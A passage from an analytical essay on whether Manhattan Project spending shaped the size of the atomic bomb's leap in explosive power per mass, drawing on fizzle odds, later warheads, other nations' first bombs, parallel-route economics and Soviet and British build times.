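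These forecasts support the size claim, but counting them as three separate successes overstates the support because the groups were not independent. The MAUD Committee built on Frisch and Peierls's work, and the academy's committee was in touch with British work. All three forecasts also concerned uranium-235, so they provide little evidence about the more difficult plutonium bomb.

More seriously, the forecasters assumed a bomb that worked properly. Frisch and Peierls warned that the parts had to come together as rapidly as possible to avoid a fizzle. The MAUD Committee added that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale. The physicists correctly calculated what a well-made bomb would do, but a program with less money might have made a worse one.

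A fission bomb would have had to be extremely bad to do no better than a chemical explosive. To match the best chemical explosive, weight for weight, either of the 1945 bombs needed to fission only about half a gram of its material. Each fissioned more than a thousand times that much. If one had fissioned only ten grams, it would still have been about twenty times as powerful as the same weight of the best chemical explosive, but the jump would have been about a hundredth of its actual size. The energy released by fission and the critical mass were the same for every country, but engineers had to decide how quickly to bring the material together and how much machinery to put around it, and those choices could change a bomb's explosive power per mass enormously.

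## Checking whether a cheaper first bomb would have been weaker

A badly made atomic bomb could have released only 1 percent as much energy as the Nagasaki bomb and still released more than any chemical explosive of the same weight. The size claim holds only if bombs that bad were impossible or not worth building, even for a government with little money.

### Grace's case against feeble bombs

New technologies often start badly and improve. Grace wasn't sure why the first jet cars to beat piston cars did so only narrowly, but guessed that people introduce a new thing as soon as they can, even if they can't do it well yet.

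She concluded that weak atomic bombs "were basically out", because the changes that make a bomb weaker also tend to stop it from exploding. To get less explosive power per mass, a designer could use less fissile material, make the whole bomb smaller, or contain the reaction less well. Each of these changes lets more neutrons miss the other atoms, and if the designer goes far enough, the chain reaction never starts.

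But because of fizzles, there is a whole range of possible explosions between a dud and a full success. The commenter who raised fizzles and the Davy Crockett under her essay also mentioned North Korea, whose first test, in 2006, was very weak. Going by the seismic waves alone, it could have been a failed atomic bomb or just a lot of ordinary explosives in a tunnel. (American intelligence soon found radioactive debris in air samples, and put the yield at less than a kiloton.)

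The person who replied about power per mass added that a weak bomb might as well not exist if it costs as much as a strong one. The commenter had already partly conceded this, suggesting that nobody made a weak bomb before 1945 because a full-strength one was easy enough, uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce, and the military wanted something powerful. Neither worked out the power per mass or the cost.

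### The smallest American warhead

The Davy Crockett was a light gun that fired a nuclear projectile, and the US Army fielded it in 1961. Its warhead weighed 23.1 kilograms, or 0.0231 metric tons, and had a yield of about 10 to 20 tons of TNT. Its explosive power per mass was therefore between

10 ÷ 0.0231 ≈ 430 and 20 ÷ 0.0231 ≈ 870.

The whole projectile weighed about 34 kilograms, which lowers the range to between 290 and 580. That is at least seven times worse than Fat Man, but 160 to 310 times better than the best chemical explosive. If the first atomic bomb had somehow been a Davy Crockett, the jump would have been a few hundredfold instead of a few thousandfold.

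Theodore Taylor put the power of pure fission warheads at 500 to 100,000 times that of TNT. The Davy Crockett, which he designed, is at about the bottom of that range. Fat Man, at about 4,300 times TNT, was only nine times as powerful as the weakest warhead in the range, and the strongest would be 23 times as powerful as Fat Man. A first bomb at the bottom of the range would still have been a 270-fold improvement on chemical explosives.

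The figure of 500 doesn't establish a physical minimum, though. Taylor was describing finished warheads, and no army orders a warhead that doesn't work properly. The ones at the bottom of his range were probably weak because the customer wanted them small. Wellerstein, who plotted the weights and yields of American nuclear weapons, found that drastic cuts in weight generally made them less efficient. Small battlefield weapons are almost the only later ones that did as badly as the 1945 bombs or worse.

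The Davy Crockett is also a poor model of what a beginner would build. It came sixteen years and well over a hundred American test explosions after the first bomb, because making a nuclear weapon that small is difficult. Designers could also get a larger explosion from a warhead that small. In the early 1970s the US rebuilt 300 warheads of this type to yield around 600 tons each. If they weighed about the same as before, each was about 26,000 times as powerful as its weight in TNT.

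### The odds of a fizzle in 1945

How the actual 1945 bomb might have failed is a better guide to how a bad first bomb would have performed. *Explosive Properties of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* (Mark, von Hippel and Lyman, 2009) quotes a letter that Oppenheimer sent to General Groves's deputy a week after the New Mexico test, with his odds for the first plutonium bomb to be used in combat. He gave a 12 percent chance of a less than optimal explosion, about 6 percent of a yield under 5,000 tons, and about 2 percent of one under 1,000 tons. Dividing those yields by Fat Man's weight of 4.7 metric tons gives the following.

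| Yield | Oppenheimer's odds | Explosive power per mass (TNT = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Full, about 20,000 tons | 88% | About 4,300 |
| Reduced, but at least 5,000 tons | 6% | 1,100 to 4,300 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 tons | 4% | 210 to 1,100 |
| Under 1,000 tons | 2% | Under 210 |

Oppenheimer added that the yield shouldn't be much less than 1,000 tons unless some component malfunctioned. A bomb whose parts all worked but which went off at the worst moment would therefore still have had roughly 210 times the power of TNT and about 115 times that of the best chemical explosive. Counted in powers of ten, such a fizzle would have made the jump a bit more than a third smaller.

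In *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, Groves (1945) gave the Army's Chief of Staff a slightly more optimistic account, in which even a premature explosion should equal thousands of tons of TNT. He also warned that a premature explosion would become more likely as the Hanford plant in Washington State made plutonium faster. In this respect, at least, the wartime hurry made a weak bomb more likely than it would have been in a slower program.

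But Oppenheimer and Groves were writing after a successful test. Before it, the project expected much less from the plutonium bomb. In April 1945, Groves predicted 8,000 to 20,000 tons for the uranium bomb and 4,000 to 6,000 for the plutonium bomb in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. In May, the Target Committee, which was choosing cities to bomb, planned for a plutonium bomb of 700, 2,000 or 5,000 tons. Before the test, Oppenheimer guessed 300 tons.

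A plutonium bomb yielding 700 tons would have had about 150 times the power of TNT for its weight, and one yielding 300 tons about 64 times. The people building the bomb evidently thought it might well be this weak, and they were planning to drop it anyway. This is hard to reconcile with Grace's view that weak first bombs weren't an option. Oppenheimer's guess of 300 tons implied a much smaller jump, but the bomb would still have been about 35 times as powerful for its weight as the best chemical explosive, a jump without precedent in the history of explosives.

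### Whether a weak bomb would have been cheaper

So a weak first bomb was possible. This matters to the role of money only if a program with less funding would have been more likely to build one, either because weak bombs were cheaper or because the program would have made more mistakes.

Edward Teller and others at Los Alamos proposed ways of testing the plutonium bomb with a very small nuclear explosion. Oppenheimer (1944), in *Memorandum On Test Of Implosion Gadget*, found all the proposals unsatisfactory, though he allowed that one might work later. He thought it would be "very much less difficult" to predict an explosion of some thousands of tons than one that released almost no energy. He decided on a test comparable to the final bomb, though perhaps as much as ten times weaker.

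Oppenheimer wanted a nearly full-sized explosion because nobody could reproduce the conditions inside a bomb in a laboratory. A peacetime program would have had the same problem, which counts against Korzekwa's suggestion that, without the pressures of war, the engineers would have started with a test device that was useless as a weapon. Decades of experiments might have made small explosions easier to control, but Oppenheimer expected some of the relevant nuclear properties to remain poorly known.

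The project came closer to choosing weak bombs in May 1944. A directive then required a bomb to yield at least the equivalent of 1,000 tons of TNT, but the head of ordnance at Los Alamos told Groves that this would have to change if the laboratory could make three or more 500-ton bombs by the same date as one 10,000-ton bomb. He expected the plutonium bomb to weigh about 10,000 pounds, so a 500-ton version would have been about 110 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT. He thought that, with luck, a bomb of 1,000 tons or more might be ready by the end of the year. But Hanford's reactors were only starting up in the last months of 1944, so there was almost no plutonium yet, even for a weak bomb.

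A poor design also tends to use more of the expensive material. In his April 1945 memorandum, Groves explained that difficulties with the plutonium bomb meant it would need more material and give less explosive effect per pound. A program short of plutonium could hardly have saved money by accepting a poor design.

The uranium bomb is probably the best evidence that wartime investment didn't set the size of the jump. Wellerstein calls it "still a very crude nuclear bomb", and it wasted nearly 99 percent of its uranium. Groves thought it so likely to work that he didn't plan a full test. Yet per unit of mass it had about 3,400 times the explosive power of TNT, four fifths of Fat Man's figure. A poorer government that could afford only the uranium route, and only the simplest bomb, would have lost very little explosive power per unit of mass. But it would have needed 64 kilograms of uranium,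 which small plants would have taken a long time to produce.

The remaining possibility is that a cheaper program would have made mistakes. A poorly funded program might have hired too few physicists, tested too little and produced a fizzle, an explosion far below the intended yield. This seems more plausible for plutonium than for uranium. But the laboratory cost far less than the plants, so a program trying to save money would have had little reason to cut design work.

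### The first bombs of other countries

Six later nuclear programs give a rough check on this. Their budgets differed greatly, and so did what they could borrow from others.

| Country | Year | Yield of first bomb | Mass | Explosive power per mass (TNT = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (Nagasaki bomb) | 1945 | About 20 kt | 4,700 kg, or 3,300 kg without outer case | 4,300, or 6,000 without case |
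| Soviet Union | 1949 | 22 kt | 2,900 kg without outer case | 7,600 |
| Britain | 1952 | 25 kt | – | – |
| France | 1960 | 60 to 70 kt | – | – |
| China | 1964 | 22 kt | Reportedly about 1,550 kg | About 14,000 |
| India | 1974 | 4 to 12 kt | 1,400 kg | 2,900 to 8,600 |
| North Korea | 2006 | Under 1 kt | – | – |

The Soviet mass comes from a reader of Wellerstein's who cited a Russian collection of documents on the Soviet program. Some of the later devices were not ready to drop from a plane, so the fairest comparison is with 6,000, the figure for Fat Man without its case.

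Four of the six had yields at least as large as Fat Man's. The British device would have had to weigh nearly 6 metric tons, and the French one about 14, to fall below 4,300, and masses that large would be surprising. France had a far smaller program than the US, but its first bomb had at least three times the yield.

India is the most useful low-budget case because its device has a published mass. Only 75 scientists worked on designing and making it. Indian officials first announced a yield of 12 kilotons, foreign analysts estimated 4 to 6, and P. K. Iyengar, a project leader, later said 8 to 10. Leaving out the mass of Fat Man's case, the device had about half of Fat Man's explosive power per unit mass on the lowest estimate and more than Fat Man's on the highest. Iyengar also said the team had designed it for 10 kilotons, so its modest yield was mostly a design choice.

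North Korea is the exception. It reportedly told China to expect about 4 kilotons, so its first test was probably both small by design and a partial failure. At a yield of 500 tons, a device as heavy as Fat Man would have been only about 110 times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, and a device of one metric ton about 500 times. North Korea's later tests were much stronger, and the sixth, in 2017, exceeded 100 kilotons. This looks rather like the jet cars, except that even the first device was probably far more powerful for its weight than any chemical explosive.

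The table mainly shows that a small budget doesn't force a country to build a weak bomb once others have shown how. All six countries knew that a bomb could work. The Soviet bomb was a copy of Fat Man, which spies had described in detail. British physicists had worked at Los Alamos, China had Soviet help in its early years, and India made its plutonium in a reactor from Canada. A poorly funded American program in the 1940s would have had nobody to copy, and might have made more mistakes. Borrowed knowledge doesn't guarantee a strong bomb, though. North Korea had sixty years of other people's experience to draw on and still got the weakest result.

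### The climb after 1945

The best argument that money affects the size of the jump is how much bombs improved after the war. By 1963 the US was producing the W56, a missile warhead with a yield of 1.2 megatons (1.2 million tons of TNT) and a demonstrated power per mass of nearly 5 kilotons per kilogram, compared with about 0.004 for Fat Man. That is an improvement of nearly 1,200-fold in eighteen years, or 3.1 powers of ten, compared with 3.4 for the original jump.

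Very little of this came from a higher physical limit. The newer weapons got much of their energy from fusion, which joins light nuclei. Wellerstein gives the limit for the usual fusion fuel as 50 kilotons per kilogram, about three times the limit for fission. The remaining factor of nearly 400 came from getting more energy out of the fuel and cutting the weight of everything else, which took years of government-funded laboratory work and testing. If money could do so much between 1945 and 1963, it may also have done a lot between 1942 and 1945.

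But the later improvement came in many steps. The W34, a small warhead that went into production in 1958, yielded 11 kilotons and weighed about 143 kilograms, which made it 77,000 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. The best pure fission warheads in Taylor's range reached 100,000 times, 23 times better than Fat Man, and fusion weapons added a further factor of 50. The first fusion weapons in service were very heavy, and designers then made them lighter. This progress is much closer to the history of jet cars, and with less money it would surely have been slower.

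Even there, the first step into fusion was large. The American device that first demonstrated fusion on a large scale, in 1952, weighed about 74 metric tons with its refrigeration equipment, so no plane could have carried it. It fits Korzekwa's description of a test device useless as a weapon. Yet it yielded 10.4 megatons, about 140,000 times as much energy as the same weight of TNT, and more for its weight than the best fission warhead in Taylor's range.

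The rise in yield per kilogram depended on what the military wanted as well as on what designers could do. In 1962 American officials thought they might get 50 megatons into a bomb of 4,500 kilograms, or 11 kilotons per kilogram. Nobody built it, and according to Taylor the best warheads reached only about 6 kilotons per kilogram. By 2013 all the weapons in the American stockpile had between 0.1 and 3 kilotons per kilogram, because accurate missiles had made very large yields unnecessary.

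All of these improvements started from a bomb that was already thousands of times as powerful as TNT. In the first jump, money could have affected only the difference between Fat Man and a bad first bomb. If a program with less money had produced Oppenheimer's 1,000-ton fizzle, its bomb would have been 20 times weaker than Fat Man, a loss of 1.3 of the jump's 3.4 powers of ten. With North Korea's yield of 500 tons from a bomb as heavy as Fat Man, the loss would have been 1.6 powers of ten. These losses are substantial, but a program that built the simpler uranium bomb would have avoided nearly all of them.

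## Identifying what the wartime money bought

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, received only about 4 percent of the money. Most of the rest paid for plants to make uranium-235 and plutonium. The spending therefore mainly affected how soon the US had enough material for a bomb and how many bombs it could make.

By Ord's figures, the US spent about $15 million in the three years before full commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after it. Grace's figure of a "nominal $19Bn" is ten times too high. The small early budget, with some help from private foundations, achieved a lot. According to Gosling, by the autumn of 1942 American scientists had discovered plutonium, purified a microscopic sample of it and enriched small samples of uranium, but they had far less than the kilograms of material that a bomb needed.

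| Part of the project | Share of cost | Which bomb needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee, except its test plutonium plant | 59% | Uranium |
| Test plutonium plant at Oak Ridge | 1% | Plutonium |
| Hanford | 20% | Plutonium |
| Los Alamos | 4% | Both |
| Other research | 4% | Both |
| Special materials, heavy water, overheads, bombers | 12% | Mostly both |

These shares cover spending up to the end of 1945, but Ord doubts that the months after the war changed them much. About two thirds of the money went on construction, so the project had to commit most of it before anyone knew how well the plants would work.

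### Why speed costs more and more

The time-cost trade-off is economists' term for the relation between how fast a project finishes and how much it costs. Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer set it out in 1962, in a book on how the US military develops weapons. Scherer (2011) recalled in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* that they described three ways to finish sooner by spending more. A manager can put more people on a task, though each addition helps less than the one before. A manager can also begin a later step before the earlier one has produced all its information, or try several approaches at once.

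*How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) reports that DuPont, the chemical company that built the Manhattan Project's Hanford site, hired more than 94,000 people to keep an average of 22,500 at work there. In November 1942 the project's leaders decided to skip pilot plants, the small trial versions normally built before a factory. On 1 December, the day before Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction, Groves told DuPont to start designing and building. Gosling blames the lack of pilot plants for repeated shutdowns and endless troubleshooting later.

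In 1961 Richard Nelson, an economist at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the Air Force, calculated the cost of trying several designs at once for an imaginary fighter plane. Each prototype costs $10 million, takes 20 months, and has a 40 percent chance of being a good design. Finishing a good design takes another $50 million and 20 months, while finishing a poor one takes another $100 million and 50 months. The Air Force builds one or more prototypes at the same time, then finishes one, choosing a good design if there is one. The average results are as follows.

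| Prototypes at once | Cost | Time | Price of each month saved by the last prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | – |
| 2 | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | Nothing: it also saves money |
| 3 | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $0.6 million |
| 4 | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $2.2 million |
| 5 | $103.9 million | 42.3 months | $4.8 million |

Scherer noticed that Nelson had left out the option of building prototypes one at a time and stopping at the first good one. With up to three attempts, that strategy costs $80.4 million on average and takes 65.7 months, which is cheaper and slower than anything in the table. Scherer (1966) had already shown in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects* that the price of saving time rises in this way under a wide range of assumptions.

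If the Manhattan Project was well along such a curve, the last few months it saved were very expensive. A modest budget cut would then have delayed the bomb only slightly, while a deep cut would have added much more delay for each dollar saved. But no one can measure the curve for the atomic bomb, because the project can't be run again with less money. Scherer admitted that research projects in general have this problem.

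General Bernard Schriever, who ran the Air Force's ballistic missile program, disputed the trade-off between speed and cost, insisting to Scherer that the quickest approach was also the cheapest. He was partly right, since overheads continue for longer on a slow project, and Peck and Scherer's own curve shows costs rising again for very slow projects.

### Four routes as insurance

Suppose that in 1942 each route to a bomb had a 40 percent chance of being ready by the summer of 1945. That figure is only for illustration. A government that backed one route would more likely than not miss the date. If it backed *N* routes, each with a chance *q* of failing, and the routes were independent, the chance that at least one would succeed is

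1 − *q*ᴺ.

If each route independently has a 40 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of four works is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 percent. The second route adds 24 percentage points, the third about 14 and the fourth about 9, although each costs as much as the first.

A government with less money could try the same four routes in turn and stop at the first success. It would still have an 87 percent chance of getting a bomb eventually. On average it would pay for 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 ≈ 2.2 routes instead of four, but it would take about 2.2 times as long.

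Some of the wartime money made a particular route to the bomb finish sooner, and the rest insured against the failure of any one route. Cutting the first kind of spending would certainly have delayed the bomb. Cutting the second would have made a great deal of difference if the remaining route had failed or run late, and none otherwise.

The 87 percent figure is probably too high because the real routes were not independent. Every route needed uranium ore, a working bomb design and a critical mass small enough to be practical. In 1942, theorists at Berkeley concluded that a bomb would need about twice as much material as they had thought six months earlier, which worsened the prospects of every route at once.

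To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 20 percent chance of some shared trouble that stops every route. Each route can still have a 40 percent chance overall if its chance is 50 percent when the trouble doesn't occur. The chance that at least one of the four works is then

0.8 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 0.75.

Even a hundred routes could not raise it above 80 percent. Scherer also warned that approaches within a single organization tend to follow the ideas its leaders favor, so they may all miss the same good idea.

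The simple model is also too pessimistic, because it treats the routes as alternatives when they could be combined. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, Sylvain Lenfle's 2011 study of the Manhattan Project, found that its managers combined routes and added new ones instead of just choosing the best one. They had left out thermal diffusion, for example, because it could not enrich uranium far enough for a bomb on its own. In mid-1944 they began building a thermal diffusion plant as a first stage, to enrich uranium from 0.7 to 0.86 percent uranium-235 before it went to the other plants.

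The Manhattan Project skipped the pilot plants and ran its routes in parallel at full size, which was expensive insurance. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson 1959) recommends parallel projects mainly for the early, cheap stages of development, when prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. Nelson used the atomic bomb to illustrate the strength of parallel work, but it fits only part of his advice. He thought parallel work suited projects with too little time to try approaches in turn, and that people should do more background research first where time mattered less.

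### Whether plutonium alone would have been enough

According to Ord, the uranium and plutonium bombs were ready within three days of each other, although the uranium route cost about three times as much. The first nuclear explosion, in New Mexico, used plutonium. Hanford, which made the plutonium, and Los Alamos, which designed the bombs, together accounted for about a quarter of the money. It therefore looks as if the US could have dropped the uranium route, saved about three quarters of the cost and tested its first bomb on the same day.

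A quarter is too low, though, because a program that made only plutonium would still have needed the test plant at Oak Ridge, bombers, most of the other research and some of the special materials. Adding all the shared costs to those of Hanford and Los Alamos brings the share to about 41 percent. The plutonium bomb cost somewhere between those two shares, very roughly $450 million to $800 million.

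Some of that money bought extra bombs. Figures from Popp and colleagues imply that each of Hanford's three reactors, running steadily at its rated power, made about 190 grams of plutonium a day, enough for a bomb in about 34 days. The first reactor started in September 1944 and the others in December 1944 and February 1945. The later two probably did more to increase the number of bombs than to speed up the first bomb. The US military believed that winning the war would take more than one bomb, so the extra bombs weren't waste from its point of view.

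The near tie between the two bombs is also weaker evidence than it seems. Ord thinks it probably came about because the project had a strict timetable and was willing to spend whatever was needed to meet it. If so, the managers were pushing both routes toward the same date, and the plutonium bomb might have been ready at a different time without the uranium bomb. It could even have been ready earlier, since abandoning the uranium route would have freed workers and scientists.

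The bigger problem is that nobody in 1942 knew plutonium would work. DuPont told Groves that mass production by 1945 was possible under the best of circumstances but unlikely. Opinions about the other routes changed constantly:

- In July 1941 the MAUD Committee dismissed plutonium and recommended separating uranium by gaseous diffusion, which forces a gas through a membrane that the lighter uranium passes slightly more easily.
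- In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, told Roosevelt that electromagnetic separation, which uses magnets to sort the atoms by weight, might be a short cut.
- In May 1942 Bush's advisers could not identify a front-runner and recommended pushing all four methods then under study.
- That autumn the same advisers considered putting everything on electromagnetic separation, until the chemist James Conant talked them out of it.
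- In November a review committee put gaseous diffusion first.

A government that could afford only one route would probably have chosen one of the uranium methods. If it had chosen gaseous diffusion, it would very likely not have had a bomb by August 1945. Trouble with the membranes kept gas out of the American diffusion plant until January 1945, even with an enormous budget.

Backing several routes as insurance also looked much cheaper in 1942 than it turned out to be, which made the decision easier. According to Scherer, planners in May 1942 expected each approach to cost about $100 million. By the end of 1945, Hanford had cost about $390 million and the gaseous diffusion plant about $500 million.

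In hindsight, the US could probably have had a plutonium bomb in the summer of 1945 for less than half of what it spent. But at the time, anyone who cut the budget by more than half would have had to gamble on one route, and plutonium was not the obvious choice.

### What money could not hurry

All the scientific work on the bomb, including Los Alamos, came to about 8 percent of the cost. Ord quotes an estimate that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part, and a third to a half of them worked at Los Alamos. Elite scientists were scarce at any price, and radar and other war projects needed them too. Ord thinks the plutonium bomb probably wouldn't have been possible in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

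A discovery in 1944 forced Los Alamos to rely on implosion, which meant squeezing the plutonium with explosives. When plutonium-239 absorbs a neutron in a reactor without splitting, it becomes plutonium-240, which is practically impossible to remove and tends to make plutonium start its chain reaction too early. The gun that worked for uranium was too slow for plutonium. Los Alamos scientists had already thought of implosion, but they had not yet made it work.

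In *Experimenting in the Unknown*, Gillier and Lenfle found that the scientists running the wartime experiments lacked adequate theory, suitable instruments and an organization set up for the work. Money could help with the instruments and perhaps the organization, but it could do less about the theory, which depended on a few people having good ideas.

Ord points out that the Americans might well have given up on plutonium if they had known about the problem earlier, because implosion was so difficult. They would then have lost the route that produced the first explosion and most of the later bombs.

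In 1944 the US had a nearly finished plutonium factory but no bomb design that could use its plutonium. If implosion had failed, only the uranium plants could have supplied a bomb. The uranium route was therefore valuable insurance, even though implosion did work by July 1945.

A smaller budget would have slowed the production of fissile material more than the design of the bomb, because building plants depended on money much more than developing ideas did. In a poorly funded program, the designers might have finished first and then waited years for enough uranium or plutonium. That supports the claim that investment set only the timing of the jump, but the delay would not have been proportional to the cut, since halving the budget would not have halved the number of good physicists.

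### Teller's lost year

Teller believed that a different choice in 1942 would have saved money and time. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford described Teller's view in *An Alternate History of the Atomic Age*, a Scientific American interview he gave while promoting a novel on the subject. Teller had told him over lunch that Groves made a bad mistake in choosing gaseous diffusion over the centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates heavier gas from lighter. By this account, the mistake cost more than half a billion dollars and delayed the end of the war by about a year. Benford added that another six months of work would have solved the centrifuge's engineering problems "without question", and that the US could have had a bomb in the spring of 1944.

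A cheaper program might have been faster, in which case the project was not on the efficient part of the trade-off between cost and speed. The history of centrifuges gives this idea some support. They later became the most efficient way to separate uranium, and Ord estimates that they were about 50 times better than the alternatives. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the US made them work with fairly minor changes, using existing engineering techniques. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it.

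But six months seems far too optimistic. *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development* (Kemp 2009) describes the centrifuge as still immature when the US abandoned it, although the country had initially led in its design. In 1942 trials, severe vibration kept breaking parts of the model centrifuge, and the project would have needed tens of thousands of machines. According to the Nuclear Museum, the wartime centrifuge could separate uranium but used huge amounts of energy and broke down after short runs. A durable one appeared only in the early 1950s, when a German prisoner of war in the Soviet Union built it.

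The centrifuge also got more than the extra six months that Benford wanted. The project's leaders cancelled plans for a production plant in November 1942, but the Army kept supporting the research until January 1944. The researchers presumably had less money and urgency by then, but more than a year of further work still did not give them a reliable machine.

The time needed for manufacturing makes the proposed date look even less likely. If the engineers had solved everything by May 1943, they would have had about a year to build and install tens of thousands of centrifuges and then enrich enough uranium for a bomb. The electromagnetic plant started its first production unit in November 1943, and accumulating enough enriched uranium for one bomb took until August 1945, even with the other plants contributing.

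Teller's figure for the savings is doubtful too. Half a billion dollars is about what the whole gaseous diffusion plant cost, so centrifuges would have had to cost almost nothing to save that much. Benford also had a personal connection to the story, since the hero of his novel is his father-in-law, Karl Cohen, who had worked on centrifuges for the project.

The centrifuge is better evidence for a slow program than for a faster wartime one. A government that could wait until the 1950s might have used centrifuges to separate its uranium without the giant plants that took up most of the Manhattan Project's budget. That would have saved a great deal of money but delayed the bomb.

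## Measuring how long later bomb programs took

The next four countries to build an atomic bomb took between four and ten years from full commitment to a first explosion, compared with about three for the United States. They gave the work very different amounts of money and priority, so their build times are some of the best evidence on how much a smaller effort delays a bomb. But scholars disagree about when several of these programs began, so estimates of the build time for the same bomb can differ by a decade or more.

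### When to start and stop the clock

Most governments looked into atomic bombs for years before trying to build one. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counted 31 countries that at least explored a weapons program, 17 that launched one, and 10 that acquired weapons they could deliver. Counting from the first exploration instead of full commitment makes a program look much slower.

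| Country | Early starting date | Build time | Later starting date | Build time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | April 1940, first meeting of the MAUD Committee | 12 years 6 months | January 1947, decision to make a British bomb | 5 years 9 months |
| Soviet Union | February 1943, order to begin a wartime program | 6 years 6 months | August 1945, new committee with unlimited priority | 4 years |
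| France | October 1945, founding of the atomic energy commission | 14 years 4 months | December 1954, prime minister's decision | 5 years 2 months |

The later dates are better for measuring build time. The Soviet wartime program had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943, according to Ord. That was enough to study reactors and bombs on paper, but far from enough to build a plutonium plant. Britain merged its program into the American one in August 1943, so it hardly had a separate program to measure for several of the years after 1940.

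Jo and Gartzke (2006), in *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"*, nevertheless date the Soviet program from February 1943 and the British one from October 1941. They count from the year a country's highest decision maker authorized a program, whatever its size. This rule suits their subject, why countries want the bomb, but it includes years when a government was spending very little.

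The later dates are also a problem, because full commitment depends on paying for production plants, and Britain and France had started on theirs before they formally decided to make a bomb. British ministers approved a plutonium-producing reactor in December 1945, and the French parliament funded similar reactors in 1952 as part of a civil program. Counting from those dates would add about a year to the British build time and about two and a half years to the French.

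The American figure of 31 to 34 months also depends on its start date, which is late 1942. Jo and Gartzke count from 19 January 1942, when Roosevelt authorized a plan to develop the weapon, and get 42 months. That is probably the fairer figure to compare with programs in other countries that are timed from a political decision.

For countries that tested a bomb as soon as they had one, the first test marks the end of the program's development time. Israel has never acknowledged having a bomb, Pakistan had a usable device long before its announced tests, and South Africa built usable devices without ever announcing a test. Our World in Data's *Country position on nuclear weapons* (2024), which follows Bleek, counts a country as possessing nuclear weapons once it has a nuclear explosive it can deliver, so a test is neither necessary nor sufficient. For these three countries, the best end point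 is the date when outsiders believe the country first had a usable device.

### The Soviet Union, August 1945 to August 1949

Stalin reorganized the Soviet program about two weeks after Hiroshima. He put Lavrenty Beria, who ran the secret police, in charge of a Special Committee that could give orders to any part of the government. The first Soviet test came on 29 August 1949, almost exactly four years later.

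The committee had no fixed budget. Artemov (2019), in *Mobilization and Competition in the Soviet Atomic Project*, describes how builders could start work without approved designs or cost estimates. The State Bank gave the project a special line of credit, and the Finance Ministry was told how much to set aside. Orders to suppliers carried a red stripe across the page, and recipients knew the penalty for not filling them.

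The cost of the first Soviet bomb is very hard to establish. According to Artemov's *Components of the Success of the Soviet Atomic Project* (2020), no single document ever set out the project's stages, deadlines and resource needs. The first long-term plan came after the 1949 test and allowed 20 billion rubles of investment for 1950 to 1954. A year later the government raised this to 27 billion, and then exceeded the new figure. Planners didn't calculate the running costs.

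The money wasn't quite unlimited in practice, because the committee's members also had to keep the rest of the economy going. After Beria's arrest in 1953, one of his former deputies in the project accused him of unreasonable thrift and recalled his complaints that they spent too much and should keep within the five-year plan.

Figures for the workforce are better, though the fullest ones are from a few years too late. Artemov counts 145,000 people working in the project's own plants and institutes in the early 1950s, another 190,000 in uranium mines and mills in Eastern Europe, and 260,000 prisoners, soldiers and other workers in the main construction organization. That comes to nearly 600,000, without counting the suppliers. Ord puts the American program's peak at a thousandth of the US population, or about 130,000 people.

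But by the early 1950s the Soviet Union was building up an arsenal, so 600,000 overstates the effort behind the first bomb. Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* reports that construction of the main sites began in 1946 and 1947, and that by late 1947 more than 20,000 prisoners were working at the plutonium site and about 10,000 at the weapons laboratory. The Soviet Union evidently used a great deal of labor where the United States had used money, and because much of that labor was forced, even complete accounts would understate the real cost.

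The Soviet government planned three plants at once, as the Americans had: one to make plutonium, one to separate uranium by gaseous diffusion and one to separate it electromagnetically. Artemov says the three looked about equally expensive to build, and nobody knew what they would cost to run until they were working. The electromagnetic plant proved far too expensive, and the government turned it into a bomb factory. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium.

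The project also paid rival factories to do the same work. Two of them, in Gorky and Leningrad, each built 20 diffusion machines of their own design by the end of 1946. The Gorky machines did better in the first round of tests and the Leningrad machines did better in the next, after which the director of the Gorky factory lost his job. By 1952 the program had developed more than 40 designs and put 17 into production.

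Uranium was the main early shortage. Soviet troops found a stock in Germany, and Ord reports that Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific head, thought this brought forward the first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year. The shortage persisted, and in April 1949 the government was still accusing the geology ministry of failing to find rich, easily mined deposits. Holloway (2004), in *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, also mentions start-up problems at the reactor and the diffusion plant.

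The Soviet reactor first sustained a chain reaction in June 1948, about 34 months after Beria's appointment, and the Soviet bomb test followed 14 months later. The first Hanford reactor had started about 32 months after Roosevelt's authorization of January 1942, and the New Mexico test followed 10 months later. The Soviet program was therefore only slightly slower than the American one at each stage, even though the war had devastated the country.

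American analysts had expected the Soviet program to take much longer. By July 1948 they gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable, according to *CIA Missed Stalins Bomb*. They repeated the forecast in a report of 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test. Their most probable date implied a build time of nearly eight years, twice the actual time.

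### Britain, January 1947 to October 1952

British scientists had helped build the American bomb, but the United States ended the partnership in 1946. On 8 January 1947 a small group of ministers decided that Britain would make its own. R Documentation's *nuclearWeaponStates*, the notes to a public dataset on the nine nuclear powers, dates the start of the British program to this decision and attributes it partly to resentment at the American refusal to share.

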